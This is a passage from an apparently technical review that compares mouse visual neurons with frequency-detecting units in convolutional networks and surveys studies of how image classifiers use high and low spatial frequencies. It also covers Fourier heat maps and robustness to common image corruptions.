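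These photographs were only 64 pixels wide, which removes much of the blur that a lens produces. The 3.2-pixel blur disc in the earlier example of a bird and a hedge would shrink to 0.9 pixels. The model may therefore have responded more to the contrast between feathers and smoother surroundings than to the contrast between sharp and out-of-focus areas.

For a cleaner test, Ding and colleagues replaced the bird and its background with striped patterns of equal brightness and contrast. They made two million pictures of each of four types and, for each neuron, recorded which type contained the crop with the highest predicted response.

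| Type of picture | Share of neurons that preferred it |
|---|---|
| One striped pattern throughout | 0.9% |
| Stripes that differ in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Stripes that differ in frequency only | 39.2% |
| Stripes that differ in both | 38.3% |

99.1% of neurons preferred a picture with a boundary, but random choice would give 75%, since three of the four types have one. The comparison with simulated cells is more informative, because 83% of the simple cells and 75% of the complex cells preferred a single pattern with no boundary. Random choice would give a difference in frequency half of the time. In the mouse model, 77.5% of neurons preferred a picture with a difference in frequency, compared with 59.9% for a difference in orientation.

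The test uses only each neuron's best picture out of eight million. A neuron that responds almost as well to plain stripes would still count among the 99.1%, so the figure shows what the neurons respond to most strongly, not how selective they are. Judged by each neuron's 100 best crops, the finer stripes lined up with the shift-tolerant part in only 66% of neurons, and the coarser stripes did in 23%.

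Ding and colleagues did not show the striped boundaries to the mice, so the evidence from living neurons for the frequency result is indirect. The two-part images that excited these neurons usually had finer detail in one part than in the other. A direct test would be to show a neuron a frequency boundary at its preferred angle and then swap the two sides. If the neuron works like a high-low frequency detector, its response should drop sharply after the swap.

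### How close is the parallel?

Ding and colleagues compare their neurons to high-low frequency detectors in the article's discussion section. They suggest that biological and artificial vision may both use two-part receptive fields with a frequency bias to detect boundaries. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, makes a bolder proposal in its abstract, that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits this. The more cautious version fits the evidence better, because the comparison relies on Schubert and colleagues' description of the detectors, and not on running the same test on neurons and network units.

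The two-part structure is very likely a property of the mouse neurons, even if some of the details are not. The model that stands in for the mouse brain is itself a convolutional network, which could by itself explain a resemblance to InceptionV1. But when simulated simple and complex cells were put through the same kind of model, they did not show a strong frequency bias. Ding and colleagues also got similar images from a model with a different architecture, and the real neurons responded to the images.

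The neurons differ from the detectors in at least three important ways. One is that the low-frequency side of a detector in InceptionV1 draws on a group of inputs that responds to coarse patterns at any angle, while the corresponding part of the receptive field in the mouse requires a particular pattern in a particular place. Ding and colleagues tried a description in which both parts tolerate shifts, which would be closer to the network, but the images it produced excited the neurons less. A bipartite neuron looks more like a texture detector joined to a simple cell.

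High-low frequency detectors are a small family of specialized units within mixed3a, whereas most of the sampled mouse neurons show the frequency bias. Perhaps few of those neurons are as sharply tuned to a change of frequency as the units in InceptionV1.

What counts as a high frequency also differs. In the striped pictures, the "high" frequencies had one cycle every 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, and the "low" ones had one every 16 to 58 degrees. Even the coarsest stripes in Klymenko and Weisstein's experiments on human viewers, with a cycle every 2 degrees, were finer than the "high" frequencies in these pictures. Mice have poor eyesight by human standards. According to *Flow stimuli reveal ecologically appropriate responses in mouse visual cortex*, tests with striped patterns imply that few mouse neurons respond to anything finer than a cycle every 2 degrees, although the way mice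 hunt suggests that their vision is more precise.

The model's input images limit the range further. They were 64 pixels wide and covered a screen about 124 degrees across, so each pixel spans about 1.9 degrees and the finest wave the images can show has one cycle every 3.9 degrees. Any finer detail that the mice saw on the screen was missing from the model's input.

It's also unclear what the mice do with these signals. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, who led the study, says that differences in texture and frequency are exactly what is needed to separate an object from its background. Behavioural experiments have shown that mice can use texture to do this, but the earlier work emphasised differences in orientation and phase. Ding and colleagues did not test whether mice get worse at finding objects when the two-part neurons are silenced.

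### What the wiring of the mouse cortex adds

Researchers can read the connections between units in an artificial network directly. The nearest equivalent for mice is MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one animal with a reconstruction of their connections from electron microscope images. Ding and colleagues used it to investigate whether neurons that tolerate more variation receive input from neurons that tolerate less.

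The usable data covered 19 neurons and the 570 neurons that receive input from them, for a total of 706 connected pairs. The controls were pairs whose branches run close together without connecting. The measure of variety is an index on which an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The index rose from the first neuron to the second by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in the controls.

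The difference is small, and it comes from 19 neurons in one mouse. It is consistent with the old idea that the brain builds tolerant neurons out of less tolerant ones, much as units in conv2d1 combine pairs of opposite filters from conv2d0. But the index measures variety in general, not frequency, so it can't show whether a bipartite neuron receives separate groups of high-frequency and low-frequency inputs. That separation would make the parallel with InceptionV1 convincing.

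### Cats and monkeys

Neuroscientists knew of neurons that detect second-order boundaries long before anyone studied AlexNet. In 1998, Mareschal and Baker reported cells in cat visual cortex that process contours marked by a change of contrast. Entezari and Bair point out that the orientation of the texture that drives such a cell may be unrelated to the orientation of the boundary it detects. They saw the same thing in AlexNet, where textures of many orientations could excite a blur-contrast boundary unit. A filter-rectify-filter scheme would also produce this behavior. The cat cells are a good precedent for the mechanism, but a contour marked by a change of contrast is different from one marked by a change of frequency.

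The monkey research that prompted the AlexNet study concerns V4, an area in the middle of the pathway that processes shape. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, recorded 65 neurons in macaques while showing them shapes with up to nine levels of blur. As expected, most neurons (42) responded less as the blur increased, but 11 (about 17%) responded most to intermediate blur.

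Oleskiw and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the neurons' blur preferences. A blurred shape covers more of the screen, but when they made the shapes 10% larger or smaller in tests of 26 neurons, the preferred blur did not shift. Blur also lowers a shape's average contrast, but 31 of 34 neurons responded differently to blurred shapes and sharp shapes with the same average intensity. A model based on the curvature of the outlines did not explain the preference either.

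Blur affects how these V4 neurons respond, but nobody knows whether any of them detect a boundary between sharp and blurred regions. Each shape was equally blurred all the way round, and pictures like that fail to reveal most of the boundary units in AlexNet. A V4 neuron that detects such boundaries could even be among the 42 that seemed to respond less to blurred shapes. The eleven that responded more to them might respond to out-of-focus areas or soft shading, as many of the AlexNet units did.

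The evidence for V2, the area between V1 and V4, is doubtful. El-Shamayleh and Movshon concluded in 2011 that V2 in macaques is probably not directly involved in representing shapes defined by texture. Entezari and Bair recommend testing V2 with more varied pictures before moving on to V4. They say experimenters first need a set of stimuli with boundaries defined by blur to test either area.

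## Do image classifiers rely on fine detail that people ignore?

High-low frequency detectors use fine detail to help find edges, but a classifier can also use it directly to identify objects. Since 2017, several groups have argued that convolutional networks depend on detail that people barely notice. Other experiments, especially those with larger photographs, found that coarse detail matters more. Part of the disagreement comes from treating frequency reliance and frequency sensitivity as the same thing.

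### Reliance and sensitivity

Frequency reliance is how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the information in a frequency band. Researchers usually measure it by removing the band from test images, or by removing everything else. Frequency sensitivity is how much an added disturbance of a given frequency changes the classifier's output or error.

To see the difference, suppose a very simple classifier computes its score for "cat" by multiplying the amplitude of each of two waves in the picture by a weight and adding the results.

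| | Coarse wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude in the photograph | 10 | 1 |
| Classifier's weight | 1 | 10 |
| Change in score if the wave is removed | −10 | −10 |
| Change in score if its amplitude rises by 0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |

The classifier relies equally on both waves but is ten times as sensitive to the fine one. Fine waves are also faint in ordinary photographs, so a network that uses them at all may need large weights for them. High-frequency noise can therefore cause many errors even if the network gets most of its information from low frequencies.

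Removing a frequency band can also understate how much a network relies on it. If the network can identify a cat from either its outline or its fur, removing one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the network uses both. Keeping only one band tests whether that band is enough for classification, not whether the network needs it.

### Networks that follow their training images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how networks could do so well on new photographs yet fail on slightly altered ones. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which a network can exploit without learning much about objects.

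To test this, they made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. The low-pass copy kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, or wavelengths of about 2.9 pixels and longer. For the other, they removed about 10% of the waves at random, the same ones from every picture. They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on the original and on each copy, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the error rates of the 200-layer network.

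| Training images | Error on ordinary images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors once the finest waves were gone. The 92-layer network behaved similarly. A much stronger low-pass filter, which removed all wavelengths shorter than about 7.5 pixels, raised the 200-layer network's error from 1.9% to 8.3% on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street.

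Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. Their results support the claim about statistics better than the claim about concepts. A network trained on low-pass images had an error of only 7.1% on such images, so the missing high frequencies contained little information that the network could not replace. About 2 points of the ordinary network's 18-point rise in error reflect lost information, and the other 16 arise because this network had learned to rely on high frequencies.

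High frequencies explain only part of the result. Removing a random tenth of the waves, coarse and fine, doubled the ordinary network's error. In contrast, the network trained on low-pass images did slightly better on ordinary photographs than on low-pass ones, even though it had never seen the fine detail in them. The comparison with people is informal, because Jo and Bengio judged from example pictures that the objects remained recognisable and did not test human observers.

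### Splitting a picture at a chosen frequency

Wang and colleagues made the claim about high frequencies more specific. They used the circle of radius r described earlier to split each picture into low-frequency and high-frequency versions, then gave both versions and the original to the same trained network and compared its predictions.

The choice of r matters a great deal. On a 32×32-pixel image, a disc of radius r = 12 contains 441 of the 1,024 coefficients, or about 43%, but about 88% of the picture's contrast energy if power falls as 1/f². The low-frequency picture therefore looks almost like the original, while the high-frequency picture looks mostly black.

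Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images, including a truck, a cat and a ship, that a ResNet-18 network classified correctly. The network was also right about the high-frequency version of each image, which looks nearly black, but wrong about the low-frequency version, which a person would recognise more easily. These cases show that a network can recognise an object from detail that people hardly see.

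These results do not show that a network usually relies on fine detail that people ignore. In a 2020 article about the research, Wang and colleagues say that they found the effect in only about 600 images, which would be 6% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They also deny that networks have a particular tendency to use high frequencies. They argue that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so a network has no reason to restrict itself to the patterns people use.

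The fine detail in these cases seems to be more than random noise. Wang and colleagues also split pictures using singular value decomposition, a standard way to separate an image's main structure from its noise, and far fewer images then showed the effect.

### Real labels and shuffled labels

Networks can memorise a training set whose labels have been randomly shuffled, which raises the question of why they learn anything general from real labels. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with real labels and another with shuffled ones. During training, they tested both on low-pass versions of the training images.

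The network with real labels learned coarse patterns first. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of the training images correctly at r = 4, where only 49 coefficients remain. The network with shuffled labels needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that worked at r = 4. Wang and colleagues conclude that real labels lead a network to use low frequencies first and add high ones later, and that shuffling the labels removes this preference.

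This makes sense if fine detail helps to tell individual photographs apart. When the labels are random, the features that cats share don't help to predict the label, so the network has to recognise each picture separately.

To find out which frequencies generalise best, Wang and colleagues trained new networks on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency pictures alone, then tested them on ordinary photographs. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

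| Radius r | Coefficients inside the disc | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The low-frequency networks did far better, and Wang and colleagues infer that low frequencies generalise better. That is probably true, but the test exaggerates the difference. A network trained on high-frequency images, which are nearly black, has never seen the strong low frequencies in an ordinary photograph, and these may overwhelm what it has learned. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained only on high-frequency images can classify such images reasonably well.

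Wang and colleagues distinguish the use of high frequencies from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of individual training images. Fine detail can predict the labels of new photographs, as long as they come from the same source as the training images. Accuracy on a test set from that source may therefore overstate how well a network will do on photographs from elsewhere.

They also derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If a network classifies a photograph correctly but fails on its low-frequency version, then that version is a successful attack, if the attack is allowed to change the image that much. But in a picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 brightness steps, the waves outside r = 12 would have a standard deviation of about 17. Removing them would usually change many pixels by more than the 8 steps that the standard test allows.

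Fine detail can also be useful to people in object detection, where the task is to locate objects as well as name them. A detector's score fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when Wang and colleagues kept only frequencies within r = 128, and to 10.7% when they kept only those outside. They point out that a person might also miss small objects in the blurred pictures. However, in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, the network detected some objects better without the fine detail, for no reason the researchers could see.

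### Removing one band at a time

A single cut-off can't show which frequencies matter within the high or the low part. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into rings and removed one ring at a time. They tested three families of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, SVHN, ImageNet photographs of animals and a set of faces. The animal and face pictures were 160 pixels wide.

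The results depended mostly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, removing the third or fourth of five rings did the most damage, and on SVHN the second or third. On the larger animal and face pictures, lower frequencies tended to matter more. The type of network changed the size of the losses but not the pattern, and its depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues suggest that the preference for certain frequencies may come from the data more than from the networks.

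Abello and colleagues then divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. By this measure, middle and high frequencies were the most important on every dataset. The two results are compatible because the second measure, the loss of accuracy per unit of change, is closer to sensitivity. As in the simple classifier above, a faint wave can matter little in total but a lot for its size. Abello and colleagues think "mid-frequency" would describe the bias better than "high-frequency", but say they found no clear-cut evidence either way.

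*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) concludes that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. This contradicts the idea that classifiers depend mainly on fine detail, but it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that classifiers sometimes use it.

### Learning which frequencies a network needs

Rings group together waves that may have little in common except their frequency. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, let an algorithm choose individual waves instead. They trained a network called VGG11 on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes and then froze its weights. A mask M multiplies each coefficient of a picture's Fourier transform by its own number, and the algorithm adjusts these numbers to minimise

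exp[(loss on masked picture − loss on original picture)²] + λ · (sum of the absolute values in M)

The loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label. The first term keeps performance the same, and the second pushes as many entries of the mask as possible towards zero. This leaves a small set of waves that is sufficient for the network.

For single photographs, the masks kept very few waves. The network classified the masked pictures as accurately as the originals, although the masked pictures looked like unrecognisable texture to a person. When Karantzas and colleagues instead removed only the selected waves, people could still recognise the objects, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%. The masks also differed enough between classes that a linear classifier could separate them.

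This is striking evidence that the network and people use different information, but it doesn't show that the network depends on high frequencies, since a mask can select waves at any frequency. The evidence also calls for caution because the mask itself may push the network towards the right answer. The algorithm uses the correct label and can adjust thousands of numbers for a single picture.

One result fits this suspicion. When Karantzas and colleagues applied masks learned from the original photographs to adversarial versions that had fooled the network, accuracy returned to its original level. The masks may have removed the waves that fooled the network, but they may also have added a pattern typical of the correct class. Applying a mask learned from one cat photograph to photographs of other cats and of dogs could help distinguish these explanations.

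### Noise in one band at a time

Few of these experiments measured what people see. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks on the same task. It used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise to one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band makes recognition much harder, the observer probably uses that band.

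The pictures were greyscale ImageNet photographs, 224 pixels wide, with contrast reduced to a fifth. The researchers added noise of four strengths in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide and centred from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven, and people could take as long as they liked. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and measured its width at half its height.

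The human curve was 1.00 octave wide, or one doubling of frequency. The narrowest network curve, for a vision transformer, was 2.30 octaves wide. The widest, for a network trained against adversarial attacks, was 5.98 octaves, nearly the full range of the test. Subramanian and colleagues describe the network curves as two to four times as wide as the human curve, although the widest is almost six times as wide.

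Networks were therefore vulnerable to noise at frequencies both above and below the human range. People are typically most affected by noise at 28 to 56 cycles per image, or wavelengths of 8 to 4 pixels, which is fairly fine detail. The networks' curves were centred on lower frequencies. This doesn't fit the simple account that people use coarse shapes and networks use fine texture.

The one-octave estimate for humans is imprecise. The bands were one octave apart, and a bell curve one octave wide falls to a sixteenth of its height one octave from its peak, so only one or two bands can have determined the width. But this imprecision can't explain the difference between humans and networks that were vulnerable across several octaves.

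A more basic problem is that adding noise to a frequency band measures how sensitive a network is to noise in that band. The network might fail because it depends on the information there, or because the noise creates false patterns that disturb units tuned to those frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise and filtering pictures give different results even in people. Their curves fairly compare how vulnerable people and networks are to noise, but they don't directly measure which frequencies each uses in a clean photograph.

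### Texture, shape and frequency

Many researchers describe the difference between people and networks in terms of texture and shape instead of frequency. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine two classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have a shape bias above 0.95. Most of the 76 networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested scored between 0.1 and 0.2, although vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored higher. Networks with narrower noise curves had more shape bias. The curve's width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and its width, centre and height together accounted for 51%.

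Those are substantial correlations for such simple measurements, but they don't establish a cause. The networks also differed in architecture, size and training data, any of which could affect both shape bias and the response to noise.

Texture also differs from high-frequency detail, since fur and elephant skin contain coarse patterns as well as fine ones, and a sharp outline contains high frequencies. Removing frequencies from pictures whose shape and texture cues conflict gives more direct evidence. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained on pictures paired with captions. Its shape bias was 0.60 on the original pictures and rose steadily with more blurring. In these pictures, at least, the texture cue depends more on fine detail than the shape cue does.

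Shape bias can also mislead, because it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network classified 1,200 heavily blurred pictures and gave 90 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 1,100 that matched neither, its shape bias would be 0.9. A rising score therefore shows that shape answers have increased relative to texture answers, but the network may not be recognising more shapes.

### Why the experiments disagree

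Picture size explains some of the conflict. A cut-off of 12 cycles removes only the finest detail from Wang and colleagues' 32-pixel pictures, but in a 224-pixel photograph the frequencies above that cut-off include an animal's eyes, ears, fur and most of its outline. "High frequencies" can therefore refer to quite different parts of an object in different studies.

The results also depend on how researchers divide the spectrum. If they split the range from 1 to 112 cycles into four bands of equal width, and power falls as 1/f², the lowest band holds about 71% of the energy and the highest only 6%. Removing the lowest band is then likely to reduce accuracy the most, whatever the network has learned. Bands with equal energy would each cover the same number of octaves, so the high-frequency ones would be very wide.

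Abello and colleagues tried to solve this by giving each ring the same "energy", but they define energy as a wave's amplitude rather than its amplitude squared. Under the 1/f rule, amplitude falls with frequency about as quickly as the number of waves rises. Their rings should therefore be close to equal in width over most of the spectrum, and the outer ones should contain much less power. That would explain why removing an outer ring changed the pixels less.

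Filtered pictures also look unlike anything in the training data. A sharp cut-off leaves faint ripples beside every edge, and these could confuse a network even if it doesn't need the missing frequencies. Jo and Bengio's results suggest that unfamiliarity can have a large effect, since adding filtered pictures to the training set reduced the error on low-pass images from 23.4% to 7.3%. A filtering test on a network trained only on ordinary photographs can't show how much of the error comes from the missing frequencies and how much from the pictures' unfamiliarity.

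Similar experiments have given different estimates of how much accuracy classifiers lose without fine detail. Jo and Bengio's 200-layer network lost about one percentage point on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs when they trained it only on frequencies up to 11 cycles. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost about ten points (from 85.6% to 75.2%) with a cut-off of 12. Jo and Bengio used deeper networks and also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, so the drop in accuracy seems to depend on how well a network learns from the frequencies that remain.

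The training pictures can also change how a network responds to fine detail. Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, trained networks on scenes with everything away from the centre scrambled into texture. These networks were more sensitive to high frequencies than networks trained on blurred scenes.

### Current models and human viewers

The strongest recent evidence comes from Wolff and colleagues, who compared networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. They used a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

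error consistency = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 80%, their error consistency is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

Wolff and colleagues found that blurring pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. Blurring also made most of the other models they tested more like people. The best blur kept about 62% of the contrast in patterns that repeat every 16 pixels, 15% in those that repeat every 8 pixels and almost none in those that repeat every 4 pixels. Stronger blur eventually reduced the agreement. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised the score to 0.35.

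Imagen, a model that generates pictures but can also classify them, held the previous record of 0.31. It also shrinks its input to 64 pixels, and the OpenCLIP result suggests that this step can explain most of its similarity to people. Earlier research had suggested that the similarity came from learning to generate pictures.

These results support the claim that a modern classifier uses fine detail that people in the experiment did not. But part of the improvement could come from blur bringing the network's accuracy closer to that of people, because error consistency can reach its maximum only when two observers are about equally accurate.

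The result also seems to conflict with Subramanian and colleagues' finding that people are most affected by noise at wavelengths of 4 to 8 pixels, which the best blur mostly removes. Different viewing conditions probably explain the conflict. Wolff and colleagues used human answers to pictures that were 3 degrees wide and stayed on the screen for 0.2 seconds. At that size, those wavelengths (28 to 56 cycles per image) are about 9 to 19 cycles per degree, which is hard to see in a brief glimpse. Subramanian and colleagues gave people unlimited time.

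Whether people "ignore" a frequency therefore depends on how large the picture is and how long they look at it. People who can study a photograph use much finer detail than the recent comparison suggests. The nearly black CIFAR-10 pictures are a clearer case of a network using something people can hardly see, but this evidence comes from a small share of one dataset and a much older network.

The evidence for current models is also uneven. Subramanian and colleagues tested both convolutional networks and transformers, but measured their response to noise. Wolff and colleagues filtered the pictures, but mainly studied models trained with captions and how closely their errors match people's. Neither experiment shows how much accuracy each type of model gets from each frequency band of a clean photograph. To measure that, researchers would need to remove the same bands, with the same amount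 of energy in each, from the same large photographs. They would also need to compare the models with people who see the pictures at a fixed size, for both short and long periods.

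## What do Fourier tests show about robustness, and does changing a network's frequency use help?

Weather, cameras and compression software damage some spatial frequencies more than others. Sensor noise adds fine speckle, while fog spreads a pale haze over large areas. A network that is very sensitive to the damaged frequencies is likely to make more mistakes, so researchers have mapped this sensitivity and tried to change it.

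### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, test a network by adding one wave at a time to its pictures. The altered picture is

X + r · v · U(i, j)

X is the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. U(i, j) is a wave that completes i cycles in one direction and j in the other. Its squared pixel values add up to 1, so the number v, called the norm, sets the wave's strength. The sign r is randomly +1 or −1, separately for each colour channel, so most waves look like coloured stripes. The researchers add each wave to many images and record the share that the network misclassifies.

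A norm is hard to picture, but it converts easily into an amplitude. The squared values of a wave with amplitude A average A²/2, so over N × N pixels its norm is A · N/√2. Setting this equal to v gives

A = v√2 / N

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used v = 4 with N = 32, which gives an amplitude of 0.18, or about 45 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. On ImageNet, v = 15.7 and N = 224 give an amplitude of 0.10, or 25 steps. Both are much larger than the 8 steps that the standard adversarial test allows. A person can easily see the stripes but still recognise the object.

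The heat map is a square chart with one cell per wave, coloured by error rate. Coarse waves are near the centre and fine ones near the edge. Cells opposite each other across the centre match, because (i, j) and (−i, −j) describe the same wave.

The edge of the chart can mark different frequencies in different maps. The CIFAR-10 map extends to the highest frequencies an image can contain. The main ImageNet maps show only the central 63 by 63 cells, which reach 31 cycles per image along each axis, or a wavelength of about 7 pixels.

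The heat-map test also adds every wave at the same strength, although fine waves are much fainter than coarse ones in photographs. Any network that uses fine waves will therefore tend to look vulnerable to them, so the map indicates how sensitive the network is to a frequency, not how much the network relies on that frequency.

### The trade-off between noise and fog

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors with waves of every frequency except the lowest. Yin and colleagues compared it with a network trained on pictures with random pixel noise and with an adversarially trained network, which learns from pictures that an attack has altered to fool it. Both were much more robust to high-frequency waves but slightly less robust to the lowest ones. With added noise no finer than one cycle across the picture, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

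To connect this with realistic damage, they subtracted each original picture from its damaged version and measured how much of the difference was at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = energy of the difference after high-pass filtering / total energy of the difference

Noise has a large high-frequency share. So do many kinds of blur, because they remove fine detail. Fog and lowered contrast have small shares. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies common corruptions to CIFAR-10, averaged over five corruption strengths. Two of the networks had a fixed filter applied to their inputs during both training and testing. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm chose to improve accuracy on clean images.

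| Pictures | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 54% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 47% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 86% | 72% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| Lowered contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 78% | 95% |
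| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 68% | 86% |

Noise training raised accuracy by 24 points on shot noise, as expected, since the training pictures were noisy too. It also raised accuracy by 23 points on glass blur, but lowered it by 18 points on fog. Yin and colleagues conclude that noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely more on low frequencies, which raises accuracy when the damage is at high frequencies and lowers it when the damage is at low ones.

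The low-pass filter results are the best evidence for this explanation. A network given only filtered images can't use fine detail, and its accuracy also rises on images corrupted by noise or blur and falls on those corrupted by fog or contrast changes. But motion blur doesn't fit the explanation well, because both noise training and adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on it.

Lowered contrast does not fit neatly into the category of low-frequency damage. Apart from shifting the mean brightness, it multiplies every wave by the same factor, and most of the change is at low frequencies only because most of a photograph's contrast is there. Training with noise might reduce accuracy on low-contrast images for a different reason, by teaching the network to ignore faint patterns, including those that remain in such images.

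The trade-off also appears on ImageNet. Noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy pictures from 45% to 70% but lowered it from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on reduced contrast. A high-pass filter that removed less than 1% of the waves, including mean brightness, raised accuracy to 65% on fog and 49% on reduced contrast but lowered it to 40% on noise. On CIFAR-10, however, high-pass filtering lowered accuracy on every corruption.

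An average over corruptions can hide such losses. The usual summary, mean corruption error, compares a network with a baseline on each corruption before averaging:

mCE = 100 × average over corruptions of (network's error / baseline's error)

Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, from 100 to 108. On fog, the error rose from 10% to 27%, or 2.7 times the ordinary network's. On glass blur, it fell from 43% to 20%, or 0.46 times the ordinary network's. Because mCE averages these ratios, it rises sharply when a network fails on images that the ordinary network handled well.

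### When the frequency account fails

Making a network less sensitive to low frequencies does not necessarily reduce its errors in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network with "fog noise" that had the same average strength at every frequency as real fog damage. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves in its heat map, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the mildest fog and from 74% to 46% in the most severe.

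The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in photographs. Another likely reason is that fog noise matches the strength of each wave in the test fog but not its phase, so it lacks the fog's spatial structure. A heat map doesn't capture that structure either, because it adds only one wave at a time.

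AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations because the test includes them, but it still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and reached an mCE of 64. Accuracy fell only on pixelation, from 73% to 71%. The heat map showed that the network trained with AutoAugment was still less robust than the ordinary network at some frequencies. Variety in training seems to have helped more than deliberately shifting the network towards high or low frequencies.

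### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

A heat map requires hundreds of test runs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) instead derives a sensitivity profile from the network's gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The paper proves that the gradient's Fourier transform gives the same information for each wave.

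For example, suppose the gradient over a row of four pixels is (3, −1, 3, −1), which is a constant 1 plus twice the finest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1). Adding 0.01 times the finest wave to the image changes the loss by 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1), or 0.08. Adding 0.01 times the coarser wave (1, 0, −1, 0) changes it by 0.01 × (3 − 3), or zero. This network responds only to the finest wave, apart from overall brightness.

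For a whole picture, the researchers average the gradient over the three colour channels, transform it, and group the waves into rings by frequency. The sensitivity at frequency k is

P(k) = power of the gradient in ring k / total power in all rings except zero frequency

They average this over 1,000 pictures. The result differs from a heat map in several ways:

- It describes extremely small changes, while a heat map uses clearly visible waves. A network can be stable against one and not the other.
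- It gives only shares of the total. If one network is ten times as sensitive as another at every frequency, their profiles are identical.
- Outer rings contain more waves, so a network that is equally sensitive to every wave has a profile that rises with frequency over most of the range.
- Averaging the channels hides opposite responses to red and green, which the coloured stripes of a heat map can reveal.

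Despite these differences, the two methods broadly agreed where Krishnamachari and colleagues compared them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies and made the most errors with medium and fine waves. For a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, both methods showed sensitivity at lower frequencies.

On ImageNet, ordinary networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones. InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer to middle and high ones. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset. Frequency sensitivity therefore depends on the images, the architecture and the training method, so a result from CIFAR-10 may not hold for larger photographs.

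### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency patterns?

Several kinds of evidence now contradict the idea that, as a general rule, adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. Many researchers had assumed this because people barely notice either the perturbations or very fine detail, and the assumption led to defences that blur or compress a picture before classifying it.

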